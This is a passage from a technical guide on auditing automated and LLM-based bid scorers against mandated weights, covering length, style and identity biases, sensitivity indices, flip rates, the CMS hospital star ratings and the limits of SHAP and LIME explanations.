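Some edits obviously should not change the total score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates several of these automatically, including new layouts, paraphrases and changes in length. It also rewrites answers so that they clearly break the scoring rules. This is a useful addition because a scorer that gives every bid 60 would pass every test that expects no change.

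An auditor can't assume a length bias in either direction, because the evidence is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. (Soumik writes in one line that all the models preferred shorter answers, but the paper's own figures contradict this.) All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

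The effect of added length also depends on what is added. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 answers to a test of personal and professional skills, which a system based on language models scores from 1 to 5. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but had no effect on the score. Adding one stock sentence about approaching the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" raised the average to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system, so an outside replication would be welcome. An auditor should test several kinds of padding, including stock phrases that bidders use.

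Human scorers may reward length more than language models do. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), essay length still had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores after controlling for the typical model's score. This suggests that a model trained on past human scores could learn to reward length, even if a model without that training would not. It doesn't prove that the human scorers were biased, because the longer essays may have been better in ways the models missed.

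Style can matter more than length. Soumik also compared the same content in plain prose and with headings and bullet points. All five models favoured the formatted version, with bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76. To check whether the formatting was a real improvement, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

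Style now also depends on which language model a bidder uses. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scorers saw only the letter, the average advantage ranged from +0.45 for letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12. Even then, in the worst pairing of writer models, about 1.8 of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote the letters.

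Some models also favoured their own writing. Pagan and colleagues cite earlier work on résumés, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), in which models preferred their own versions to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. An auditor can test for this by having several models, including the scoring model, rewrite the same bid.

To measure the weight of the bidder's identity, the auditor changes only the bidder's name or description. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, combined five personal attributes into 32 profiles and had 18 models rate each ten times for a loan, a job interview and a flat. With the same finances or work record, Black applicants scored higher than white applicants by 0.94 points out of 100 for the loan, 1.14 for the interview and 1.62 for the flat. Women scored 0.37 to 0.72 points higher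 than men. These effects are small, but bid A leads bid B by only one point.

Chupilkin's 17,280 ratings come from just three base applications, so they may not carry over to other loans or jobs. The prompts also stated race and gender outright, while Hoffmann and colleagues signalled gender and ethnicity through first names and found almost no average effect. In addition, 14% of the job interview ratings were 100, the maximum. Those scores can't rise, which may hide part of an effect, so an auditor should use base bids with middling totals.

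An applicant's institution can affect scores as much as personal attributes. Howell, Wang and colleagues (*Prestige over merit*, 2025) submitted ten scientific papers to GPT-4o-mini under invented names from Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious universities nearby. The model gave the same papers lower quality scores when they carried the less prestigious affiliations, in the physical, biological and social sciences. The closest equivalent in procurement is a famous contractor competing with an unknown one.

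Incumbency, meaning that the bidder already holds the contract, needs its own edit. Both versions should describe the same experience, but only one should mention that the firm is the current supplier. A name or a label has no scale from 0 to 100, so the tolerance has to be set in points. A tolerance of half a point would require about 4,330 scored applications if the scores have random errors of 5 points, so it makes sense to reduce those errors first.

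### Pairs that should tie and bids that should win

The auditor can also test the exchange rates directly by building pairs of bids that have equal totals under the mandated weights. In this table, each bid's sub-scores appear in the order quality, price, environment, and all bids have a length of 50.

| Trade-off | First bid | Second bid | Lawful total of both | Totals from the faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
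| Quality against price | 80, 50, 60 | 62, 80, 60 | 67 | 61.5 and 64.2 |
| Quality against environment | 80, 60, 30 | 60, 60, 80 | 64 | 61.5 and 59.5 |
| Price against environment | 60, 80, 30 | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60.5 and 57.5 |

The auditor can find the rate the scorer uses by adjusting one bid until it ties with another. Bid A is the first bid in the top row. Bid B, with a price sub-score of 80 and the same environment sub-score as A, should need a quality sub-score of 62 to tie with A. The faulty scorer ties them when B's quality is 54.3. It therefore treats 25.7 points of quality as worth 30 points of price, a rate of 1.17 points of price per point of quality instead of 1.67.

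A scorer that halves every total and adds 50 passes these tests, as it should where only the order of the bids matters. A scorer that ignores the bids also passes, so the auditor needs to add some near-ties in which one bid is slightly better and should win.

A bid that is better on every criterion should always beat its rival, whatever the weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found that models can fail even this simple test. They gave six open-weight models pairs of short answers to simple tasks, with five pass-or-fail criteria. All six models handled every one-sided pair correctly when the prompt stated which answer was better on each criterion, but their accuracy ranged from 45% to 75% when they had to read the answers themselves.

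The faulty scorer passes this test if both bids are equally long. A bid that is 5 points better on every criterion gains 1.75 + 1.50 + 0.50 = 3.75 points, but a rival whose length index is 16 points higher gains 4 points from length and wins. In some pairs, the worse bid should therefore be longer or have some other feature suspected of acting as a proxy.

Pan and colleagues also found that models sometimes favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, even when told not to, which could distort weights. They instructed six models to declare the result undetermined when each answer was better on some criteria, and not to go by the majority of criteria. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of these cases. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders of presentation, that answer was ahead on more criteria. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, three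 models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements, so the tendency may be fading.

A model that counts criteria in this way gives them all equal weight. Another pair of bids that tie under the mandated weights can detect it. Suppose one bid leads by 20 points on quality and the other leads by 20 points each on price and environment. Under the mandated weights, the quality lead is worth 10 points and the other two leads together are worth 10, but this model will score the second bid higher.

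### Restating the weights

If the scorer is a prompted language model, the auditor can change the weights in a copy of the prompt and repeat the experiment. Suppose the new prompt swaps the weights of quality and price, so that quality drops from 0.50 to 0.30 and price rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The measured weight of quality should then fall by 0.20. If it falls only from 0.35 to 0.30, the change is a quarter of what it should be.

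This test is useful even when the measured weights were correct to begin with. If those weights stay the same after the auditor changes the prompt, the model matched the law only by coincidence, and its weights will be wrong once the agency publishes a notice with different ones.

The closest published version comes from exam marking. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited mark schemes so that they could calculate exactly how much each mark should change, then divided the actual change by the required one. A ratio of 1 means the mark changed by the required amount, and 0 means it did not change. When they moved the boundaries between bands of marks, the average distance from 1 was 0.07 to 0.14 across seven graders. When they rescaled the total number of points, it was 0.50 to 0.73, so the marks were often closer to the old scale than to the new one. Rescaling is arguably more like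 a change of weights, which is a bad sign for agencies that put weights in a prompt. But all seven graders were versions of one small model with 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may do better.

Wu and colleagues had to treat marks of zero separately, because a zero stays zero however many points a question is worth. For the same reason, the auditor shouldn't use bids that score zero on a criterion.

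*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) made a more drastic edit, reversing the meaning of a criterion while leaving the answers unchanged. This should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and only some pairs were checked by hand, so faulty reversals may explain part of the failure.

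Rewording a prompt can shift scores by itself, so the auditor also needs a control that keeps the weights but reorders or rewords the criteria. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) used both changes and found larger shifts in methods that rely more directly on the wording of the scoring rules. If the control moves the measured weight of quality by 0.04, a change of 0.05 after restating the weights is little evidence that the restatement had an effect.

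Better results with stated weights don't prove that a model follows them. In *One for All* (2025), models that evaluated suppliers benefited more from worked examples when the prompt also gave weights. The weights could have helped just by indicating which criteria to look at. Cao and colleagues conclude that a rubric gives no direct control over how much each attribute counts.

A model can also change its weights by the required amount and still apply the wrong ones. If the measured weight of quality falls from 0.35 to 0.15 after the swap, it has changed by the required 0.20, but the weight in the new prompt is 0.30. The auditor has to compare the new measured weights with those in the new prompt as well as with the old measured weights. The test doesn't work for a model trained on an archive, since there are no written weights to change.

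### Edits that change too much

The greatest practical difficulty is that an edit meant to change one criterion's score can also change another's. A stronger environmental plan usually contains more technical detail, which evaluators may reward under quality. Suppose that raising the environment score from 40 to 80 also raises the quality score by 5 points. The total under the legal weights then rises by 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 points, and the measured weight of environment is 0.26 instead of 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.05, a scorer that applies the weights perfectly would fail the test.

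Independent evaluators can catch this if they score every version on all the criteria. The auditor can then rewrite the edit or use the evaluators' average scores in a regression in place of the intended levels. The regression works well despite a small leak because environment and quality still vary mostly independently.

Parts of the application that the auditor didn't edit can also reveal the applicant's identity. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from their ten papers, but GPT-4o-mini still identified who had written six of them, even though the papers were published after its training. Its training data had apparently included earlier drafts or press coverage. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers. A well-known contractor could likewise be identified from the past projects or the patented process named in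 its bid, and a test that swaps only the firm's name would then understate the effect of identity.

Some combinations are unrealistic. Hoffmann and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to isolate each attribute, not represent the market. An auditor has less freedom, because an agency can object that its model was never meant to score such bids. A short, excellent proposal is unusual but possible, and the claim in the running example explicitly covers it. But a two-page bid with complete technical and environmental plans may be impossible to write. The auditor can leave out the few combinations that no bidder could submit and estimate the effects by regression, though the estimates will be somewhat less precise. It also helps to make single edits to real bids and check that the effects are similar. Even a realistic design gives every combination equal weight, so its averages do not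 show how much each criterion influences the ranking in a real pool of bids.

The hardest features to judge are those that are partly a proxy and partly legitimate evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model marked developers down for charging either less or more than the client's target. Its explanations suggested that a low rate might indicate limited experience, which a human recruiter might also think. But if a notice says that price counts for 30% by a fixed formula, a cheaper bid has to gain points for its price, and the scorer can't deduct them for suspected low quality that nothing else in the bid supports. Comparing only the lowest and highest rates, €300 and €500 a day, could have missed this pattern, because the model penalised both.

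Which features are legitimate usually depends on the notice. Walsh and Ivan's test measures skills such as teamwork, so spelling should not affect the score, though it should in a language exam. A firm's record on the current contract is relevant only if past performance is a criterion. Pagan and colleagues traced the preference for certain cover letters partly to how closely the text matched the job advertisement. A close match could mean that the applicant had understood the job or had merely repeated keywords.

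In such cases the auditor should test the effect of relevant detail separately from the effect of length alone. The longer bid in one pair can describe the inspection schedule in detail, while the longer bid in another pair repeats the tender documents. If independent evaluators give the detailed bid 10 more points for quality, its total should rise by 5 under the lawful weights, and the repetition should add nothing to the other bid's total.

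## Measuring how much each criterion drives the ranking

An auditor can measure a criterion's coefficient with controlled changes, and its share of influence in a real pool of bids with global sensitivity analysis. This method divides the variance of the totals (their average squared distance from the mean) among the criteria.

If the criteria are uncorrelated, the variance of the lawful total is

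Var(S) = 0.50²σ²(quality) + 0.30²σ²(price) + 0.20²σ²(environment)

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the sub-scores on each criterion. Each term divided by the sum is that criterion's share of influence. The table gives the shares for two competitions, one in which all three spreads are equal and one in which the quality scores bunch together.

| Criterion | Mandated weight | Share with equal spreads | Share with spreads of 5, 20 and 10 points |
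|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.50 | 66% | 14% |
| Price | 0.30 | 24% | 78% |
| Environment | 0.20 | 11% | 9% |

(Rounding makes both columns add up to 101%.) The formula is correct in both competitions. In the competition with equal spreads, quality has more influence than its weight suggests because the variance depends on the square of the weight. In the other competition, the bids are so similar in quality that price mostly decides the order.

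### Three ways to divide the variance

These simple shares no longer work when criteria are correlated or when a learned scorer combines them nonlinearly, so analysts use more general indices. In the formulas below, T is the scorer's total, xᵢ is the sub-score on criterion i, and the vertical bar means "given".

First-order index = Var(mean(T | xᵢ)) / Var(T)

The auditor can measure how much quality influences the totals with the "correlation ratio", which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. To calculate it, the auditor plots the totals against the quality scores, fits a curve through the average total at each score, and divides the variance along that curve by the variance of all the totals. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, interpret the ratio as the expected proportional fall in the variance of the totals if one could hold the criterion constant. When the curve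 is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the criterion and the total.

Total index = mean(Var(T | all the other criteria)) / Var(T)

A criterion's total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if one fixed every other criterion. It includes interactions, which the first-order index leaves out. Suppose a scorer rewards a strong environmental plan in bids of above-average quality and penalises it equally in the rest. The average effect of environment is then zero, so its first-order index is zero, but its total index is positive.

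Shapley effect = Σ [m! (k − m − 1)! / k!] × [c(u and i) − c(u)]

Here k is the number of criteria, u is any group of m criteria that excludes criterion i, and c(u) is the share of the variance that the group explains. The sum runs over all such groups. In practice, one adds the criteria one at a time in every possible order, records how much more of the variance each explains when it joins, and averages the results. Shapley effects always add up to 100%. (Shapley values, which explain a single prediction, divide up one score instead of the variance across many.)

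The three indices can differ greatly when criteria are correlated. Suppose quality and environment correlate at 0.6 under the lawful formula, while price is unrelated to both and all criteria have the same spread.

| Criterion | Mandated weight | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.50 | 77% | 32% | 54% |
| Price | 0.30 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Environment | 0.20 | 50% | 5% | 28% |
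| Sum | 1.00 | 145% | 55% | 100% |

A bid's environment score alone accounts for half the variance in its total, mostly because bids with good environmental plans also tend to be good on quality. Once quality and price are known, environment accounts for only 5% of the variance. In this case, the Shapley effect of environment is the average of these two figures.

The total index is the most useful one for an auditor looking for proxies. Suppose length is loosely correlated with quality and environment, as in the archive used for the regressions, and the criteria are uncorrelated with each other. The lawful formula does not use length, but two of the indices still attribute considerable influence to it.

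| Index for length | Lawful formula | Faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 38% | 61% |
| Total | 0% | 7% |
| Shapley | 18% | 34% |

Only the total index is zero when the scorer ignores length. An auditor who relied on another index could wrongly report that length "drives 38% of the score" for such a scorer.

The first-order index can be estimated from just logs and independent sub-scores. The total index is best estimated by rewriting one feature of a bid several times, keeping the rest fixed, and querying the model on each version. The new values should be plausible for a bid with those other scores, or the result will describe a pool of bids that doesn't exist.

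### Published rankings that miss their own weights

Paruolo and colleagues calculated first-order indices for six published indices of countries and universities. These examples come from three of them.

| Index | Component | Weight | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income per person | 33% | 84% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
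| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 54% |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Staff-to-student ratio | 20% | 21% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 64% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

Income has three times the weight of enrolment in the Human Development Index but almost the same influence. The index's four components correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, so they rank countries similarly. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components with the same weight have very different influence because some components are negatively correlated. The 2010 version of the Human Development Index came closest to matching its stated weights. Its three components were weighted equally and had first-order indices of 84% to 90%.

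Paruolo and colleagues then looked for weights that would produce the stated influence. If each component has a straight-line relationship with the total, exactly one set of weights does this, but some of them may be negative, which would penalise a country for doing well. Negative weights appeared in four of the five indices they tried. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which would need a weight of 0.41 on "sustainable world" and only 0.07 on "well-balanced society".

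A case with two criteria shows why there may be no acceptable solution. Suppose the criteria correlate at 0.8 and have equal spreads. Even if the second criterion has zero weight, its scores still explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the totals. Any positive weight raises its influence relative to the first. A buyer who wanted the first criterion to have twice the influence of the second would therefore have to give the second a negative weight.

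Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, used a computer search to find the weights that bring each component's influence as close as possible to what was intended, even where the relationships are curved. The search worked well for an index of how much water European landscapes retain, which has five weakly correlated components. Equal weights had given slope three times the influence of groundwater, but weights between 0.10 and 0.29 gave all five components equal influence.

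The search was much less successful for the Resource Governance Index, which rates how 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. One of its four components, reporting practices, was supposed to count for 40% but had only 30% of the influence (after rescaling the components' influence to add up to 100%). Reaching 40% required weights of 1.30 on reporting and −0.46 on another component. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, the search put almost all the weight on reporting and still reached only 37%. South Africa would have dropped 31 places. They recommend using such weights to learn about an index and advise against applying them blindly.

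They also split the first-order index into a part that comes from the criterion itself and a part that comes from its correlation with the others. They predict each criterion from the others and measure how much of the variance in the score the unpredicted remainder explains. In the example with correlated criteria, environment's index of 50% splits into 5% of its own and 45% shared with quality. If nearly all of a criterion's influence is shared, changing its weight may hardly affect the ranking.

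### The hospital star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rates US hospitals from one to five stars. Under its old method, CMS fixed some of the weights and used a statistical model to learn the others. YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a consultation paper by the agency's contractor at Yale, describes this method. Mortality, readmissions, safety and patient experience each had a fixed weight of 22%, and three smaller groups of measures had 4% each.

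Within each group, CMS used a latent variable model, which assumes that one unobserved quality underlies all the measures. The model estimated from the data how closely each measure reflected that quality. These estimates, called loadings, determined how much each measure counted, so CMS did not set those weights in advance.

Six of the eight measures in the safety group were infection rates. One of the other two, a composite of patient safety indicators called PSI-90, had a loading above 0.90, while no other measure exceeded 0.20. Infections therefore had little effect on a hospital's safety score, even though the safety group as a whole had its official weight of 22%.

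The contractor tried other ways of accounting for differences in how precisely hospitals' results were measured. The loadings for the February 2019 data changed as follows.

| Safety measure | Weighted by patient numbers or similar (the method in use) | Weighted by confidence interval | No weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
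| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

A technical choice about precision thus largely determined which kind of harm counted. It could also change how a hospital compared with others. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that when a study of 674 hospitals gave the eight measures equal weight and took case numbers into account, one hospital's safety score rose from −2.35 to +1.65, from below average to above average.

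Rush University Medical Center in Chicago also investigated the formula and found that PSI-90 had dominated the first four releases, but that hip and knee complications made up 98% of the safety score in December 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Rush University Medical Center*. Hospital Peer Review's *Medical center says CMS star ratings miscalculated* reported that CMS disputed Rush's findings, and the consultation paper describes PSI-90 as dominant throughout. Rush and the consultation paper both found that one of the group's eight measures dominated it.

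When CMS recalculated the ratings in July 2018, 152 of 3,630 hospitals moved by two or more stars, compared with 69 of 3,600 in the previous update. CMS had used the same method on updated data, which included a revised version of PSI-90. It withheld the new ratings and, starting in 2021, replaced the model with a simple average that weights the measures in a group equally. CMS explains in *CY 2021 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System and Ambulatory Surgical Center* (2020) that hospitals can better anticipate equal weights.

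Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, and CMS later decided that safety should count for more. CMS (2025) announced that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety could no longer receive five stars and would automatically lose a star in later years. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports that, on 2024 data, the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, and the automatic deduction would have lowered the ratings of 459. An agency that wants to guarantee that a criterion has an effect can write a rule like this, which everyone can read in advance.

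### Coefficients or influence?

Specialists disagree about what a weight should mean. Kovacic, in *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists two meanings, the relative importance of the indicators and the trade-off between them. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, accept that weights in a sum are trade-offs. But they argue that the people who set the weights mean them as importance, so it makes sense to measure how far the result departs from that intention. Some developers, for example, give experts 100 tokens to distribute among the indicators, with more tokens for the more important ones.

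This argument has some force in procurement. If a council announces that quality counts for 50%, but quality explains 14% of the variation in scores, residents could reasonably feel misled, even if the arithmetic was right.

Saltelli and colleagues describe a method, dating back to Condorcet in the 18th century, in which weights do reflect importance. It compares two candidates on each criterion and gives that criterion's whole weight to the better one. Bid A would get 0.50 for quality, bid B would get 0.30 for price, and they would split the 0.20 for environment, so A would win by 0.60 to 0.40. But a one-point lead on quality would count as much as a 20-point lead, which is inconsistent with a notice that specifies a weighted sum.

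Requiring each criterion's influence to match its prescribed weight creates worse problems. For the influence to match 50, 30 and 20 in the competition with equal spreads, the scorer's weights would have to be 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. In the competition where the quality scores are close together, they would have to be 0.66, 0.13 and 0.21. The buyer could not publish these weights in advance, which is also the main legal objection to this reading. One extremely expensive bid could also increase the spread of price scores and so change the weights for everyone else.

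Testing influence can detect a scale that obscures differences in quality, as in the Flemish survey. For an overall-score model, measuring the weights will usually detect this too, as long as independent evaluators supply the quality scores. If those evaluators also score the bids close together, neither test can show whether the bids were equally good.

An auditor should therefore compare the scorer's coefficients with the prescribed weights, and use influence as a further check. Influence should be measured against what the lawful formula produces on the same bids. For example, we can suppose that length varies independently with a spread of 10 in the competition with spreads of 5, 20 and 10 points.

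| Feature | Mandated weight | Influence under the lawful formula | Influence in the faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.50 | 14% | 7% |
| Price | 0.30 | 78% | 78% |
| Environment | 0.20 | 9% | 2% |
| Length | 0 | 0% | 13% |

Comparing the last two columns shows that length influences the ranking at the expense of quality and environment. The treatment of price is the one thing both scorers get right, so an auditor who compared price's 78% with its weight of 30% would wrongly fault them both.

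### How often the winner changes

Bidders care more about who wins than about variance. The flip rate is the share of competitions in which the scorer picks a different winner than the mandated formula does. To measure it, the auditor applies the formula to independent sub-scores from each past competition and compares the resulting winner with the scorer's choice.

Suppose each competition has two bids, all scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 for each sub-score, and length follows the loose pattern from the archive. The faulty scorer's totals then correlate with the lawful ones at r = 0.96, as before. For bell-shaped scores, the flip rate depends only on this correlation:

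flip rate = arccos(r) / π ≈ 0.087

The scorer picks the lawful winner in 91% of competitions, which sounds reassuring. But the errors are concentrated in the close ones.

| Winner's lead under the lawful formula | Share of competitions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 12% | 39% |
| 2 to 5 points | 18% | 18% |
| 5 to 10 points | 26% | 3% |
| More than 10 points | 44% | Less than 0.1% |

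The scorer does only a little better than a coin toss in the closest 12% of competitions, which produce more than half of all the flips. The easy competitions raise the overall accuracy because almost any sensible scorer would get them right. For the same reason, overall figures are hard to interpret without a breakdown by margin, including the finding that experts adopted the Hefei model's conclusions in 91.17% of cases.

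It also matters who gains from the flips. In this example, the wrongful winner's bid is always longer than its rival's, relative to the length that each bid's quality and environment scores would predict. To overturn a one-point lead, it needs at least four extra points on the length index. A scorer with random errors of the same size would change just as many winners but not systematically favour wordy firms. The auditor should therefore list the flipped competitions and check what the wrongful winners have in common.

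Some apparent flips come from errors in the evaluators' quality scores. If those scores have a reliability of 0.8, a scorer that applies the law perfectly to the true qualities will seem to pick the wrong winner in 12% of these two-bid competitions, a higher rate than the faulty scorer's with exact sub-scores. As a baseline, the auditor can measure how often two independent panels disagree about the winner when both use the mandated formula. The auditor can also test the scorer on bids constructed so that the evaluators agree on how they differ in quality.

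Flip rates from small archives are also imprecise. If the auditor finds 4 flips in 50 competitions, the measured rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. For grant schemes with many winners, counting the applications that cross the funding line in each direction is more informative.

### The smallest shift that changes the winner

The auditor can also calculate how large an error in the weights would change each competition's outcome. Bids A and B tie when 0.02 of the weight moves from quality to price. Both changes reduce A's lead, because A is 20 points ahead on quality and 30 behind on price. Other shifts would have to be larger to produce a tie.

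| Weight moves from | Weight moves to | Shift that produces a tie | Resulting weights (quality, price, environment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Price | 0.020 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.20 |
| Environment | Price | 0.033 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Quality | Environment | 0.050 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 |

In general, the smallest shift is the winner's lead in the total divided by the gap between its best and worst differences from the rival. Here that is 1 / (20 − (−30)) = 0.02. With several rivals, the auditor repeats the calculation for each and takes the smallest result. (The answer is only valid if the criterion that loses weight has that much to lose.)

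The calculation needs only the sub-scores and the mandated weights, so the auditor can do it for the whole archive before running the model and use the results to set the tolerance.

The direction of an error in the weights matters as much as its size. Moving 0.10 from price to quality would break the law by a wide margin, but it would increase A's lead from 1 point to 6. The faulty scorer moves 0.15 from quality to length, where A and B score the same. A shift of 0.05 would produce a tie, so 0.15 is enough to put B ahead.

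## Reading the model's internals and its own explanations

When an auditor asks how a model weighs the criteria, the agency or its vendor may offer a chart of the features that mattered most, or the reasons the model wrote beside each score. If the agency runs the model on its own computers, the auditor may also be able to examine the calculations inside it. Such evidence can suggest proxies to test and help explain a weight the auditor has measured with controlled changes, but it rarely gives the weight itself.

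### What a SHAP value measures

Importance charts often come from SHAP, which divides one application's total score among its features. SHAP starts from the average total of a set of comparison applications and adds the application's own feature values one at a time, filling in the rest with values from the comparison applications. It averages each feature's contribution over the different orders in which the features can be added, as Shapley effects do for the variance. The resulting SHAP values add up to the gap between the application's total and the average total.

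If the scorer is a weighted sum, the result is simple:

SHAP value = weight × (the application's value − the average value)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for independent features. Suppose the average bid in the running example scores 60 on every criterion and has a length of 60, so the faulty scorer's average total is also 60.

| Feature | Weight in the scorer | Bid A's value | SHAP value for A | Bid B's value | SHAP value for B |
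|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.35 | 80 | 7 | 60 | 0 |
| Price | 0.30 | 50 | −3 | 80 | 6 |
| Environment | 0.10 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Length | 0.25 | 50 | −2.5 | 50 | −2.5 |
| Sum | | | 1.5 | | 3.5 |

Adding the sums to 60 gives the earlier totals of 61.5 and 63.5. Quality has a SHAP value of 7 for one bid and 0 for the other, although its weight is 0.35 for both. Environment has a SHAP value of 0 for both bids, and would under any weight, because both bids are average on it.

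Averaging SHAP values over many bids doesn't recover the weights. Importance charts usually rank features by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign. For a weighted sum, that average is the weight multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean, so it depends on how much the bids differ. In the competition where quality, price and environment have spreads of 5, 20 and 10 points, the average SHAP sizes under the lawful formula are 2.0, 4.8 and 1.6 if the scores follow a bell curve. The chart would show price as more than twice as important as quality even though the scorer applied the mandated weights exactly.

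The weight is the slope of the SHAP value against the feature. From bid B to bid A, quality rises by 20 points and its SHAP value rises by 7, which gives a weight of 7 / 20 = 0.35. From A to B, price rises by 30 points and its SHAP value rises by 9, which gives 0.30. The weights for environment and length have to come from other bids, because A and B don't differ on them. An auditor with SHAP values for a whole archive can plot each criterion's SHAP values against its sub-scores and read all four weights from the slopes. A bend in a plot shows that the weight changes, for example if the weight on quality drops above a sub-score of 60.

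LIME, another common method, comes closer to measuring weights directly. It makes many altered versions of one bid, has the model score them, and fits a small linear formula to the scores, counting the versions closest to the original more heavily. If every feature is in its original units, the coefficients are slopes, and for the faulty scorer they should be close to 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25. The coefficients apply only to bids similar to the original.

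SHAP and LIME measure different things, so their rankings can differ. In a study of credit scoring, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. An auditor who receives a ranking therefore needs to know which method produced it.

### From sentences to criteria

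All of this assumes a table of numbers, but an overall-score model takes text as input, which contains no quality sub-score that the software could swap for another value. One solution is to treat each sentence as a feature. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that rate classroom transcripts. The SHAP value of a sentence is then the number of points it adds to or takes from the total.

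To measure a criterion's weight, the auditor also needs to know how much the passage is worth on that criterion. Suppose independent evaluators agree that one page of a proposal adds 10 points to its quality. Removing the page should lower the faulty scorer's total by 3.5 points, which gives a measured weight of 0.35. But deleting the page also shortens the proposal. If the length index drops by 6, the total falls by another 1.5 points, and the measured weight becomes 5 / 10 = 0.50, which matches the lawful weight. The auditor can avoid this by replacing the page with neutral text of the same length, but that is a controlled change, and SHAP has only helped to choose the passage.

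The mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) note in *llmSHAP*. They found that whether the guarantees hold for a language model depends on how the method is implemented. If a model's totals vary by several points from run to run, a SHAP value of 1 for a sentence may be noise.

### Credit for features the model ignores

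When features are correlated, two versions of SHAP can lead to opposite conclusions about a proxy. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values typical of applications that share the known features.

Suppose the lawful formula scores bid A, and length is loosely correlated with quality and environment, as in the archive used for the regressions. Bid A's length is 10 below average. In that archive, such bids average 6 points lower on quality and 4 lower on environment, so their expected lawful total is 0.50 × 6 + 0.20 × 4 = 3.8 points lower. The observational version of SHAP attributes part of this difference to length, although the formula never uses length. The table shows the SHAP values for bid A when all features have equal spreads and follow a bell curve.

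| Feature | Lawful formula, interventional | Lawful formula, observational | Faulty scorer, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10.0 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Price | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Environment | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Length | 0 | −2.3 | −2.5 |

An auditor who saw only the length figures could hardly tell the lawful scorer in the middle column from the faulty one on the right.

Observational SHAP can give importance to a feature the model doesn't use, including on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used records of 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance, while observational SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model. In a linear example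 in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a feature with a coefficient of zero receives as much observational credit as one the model uses.

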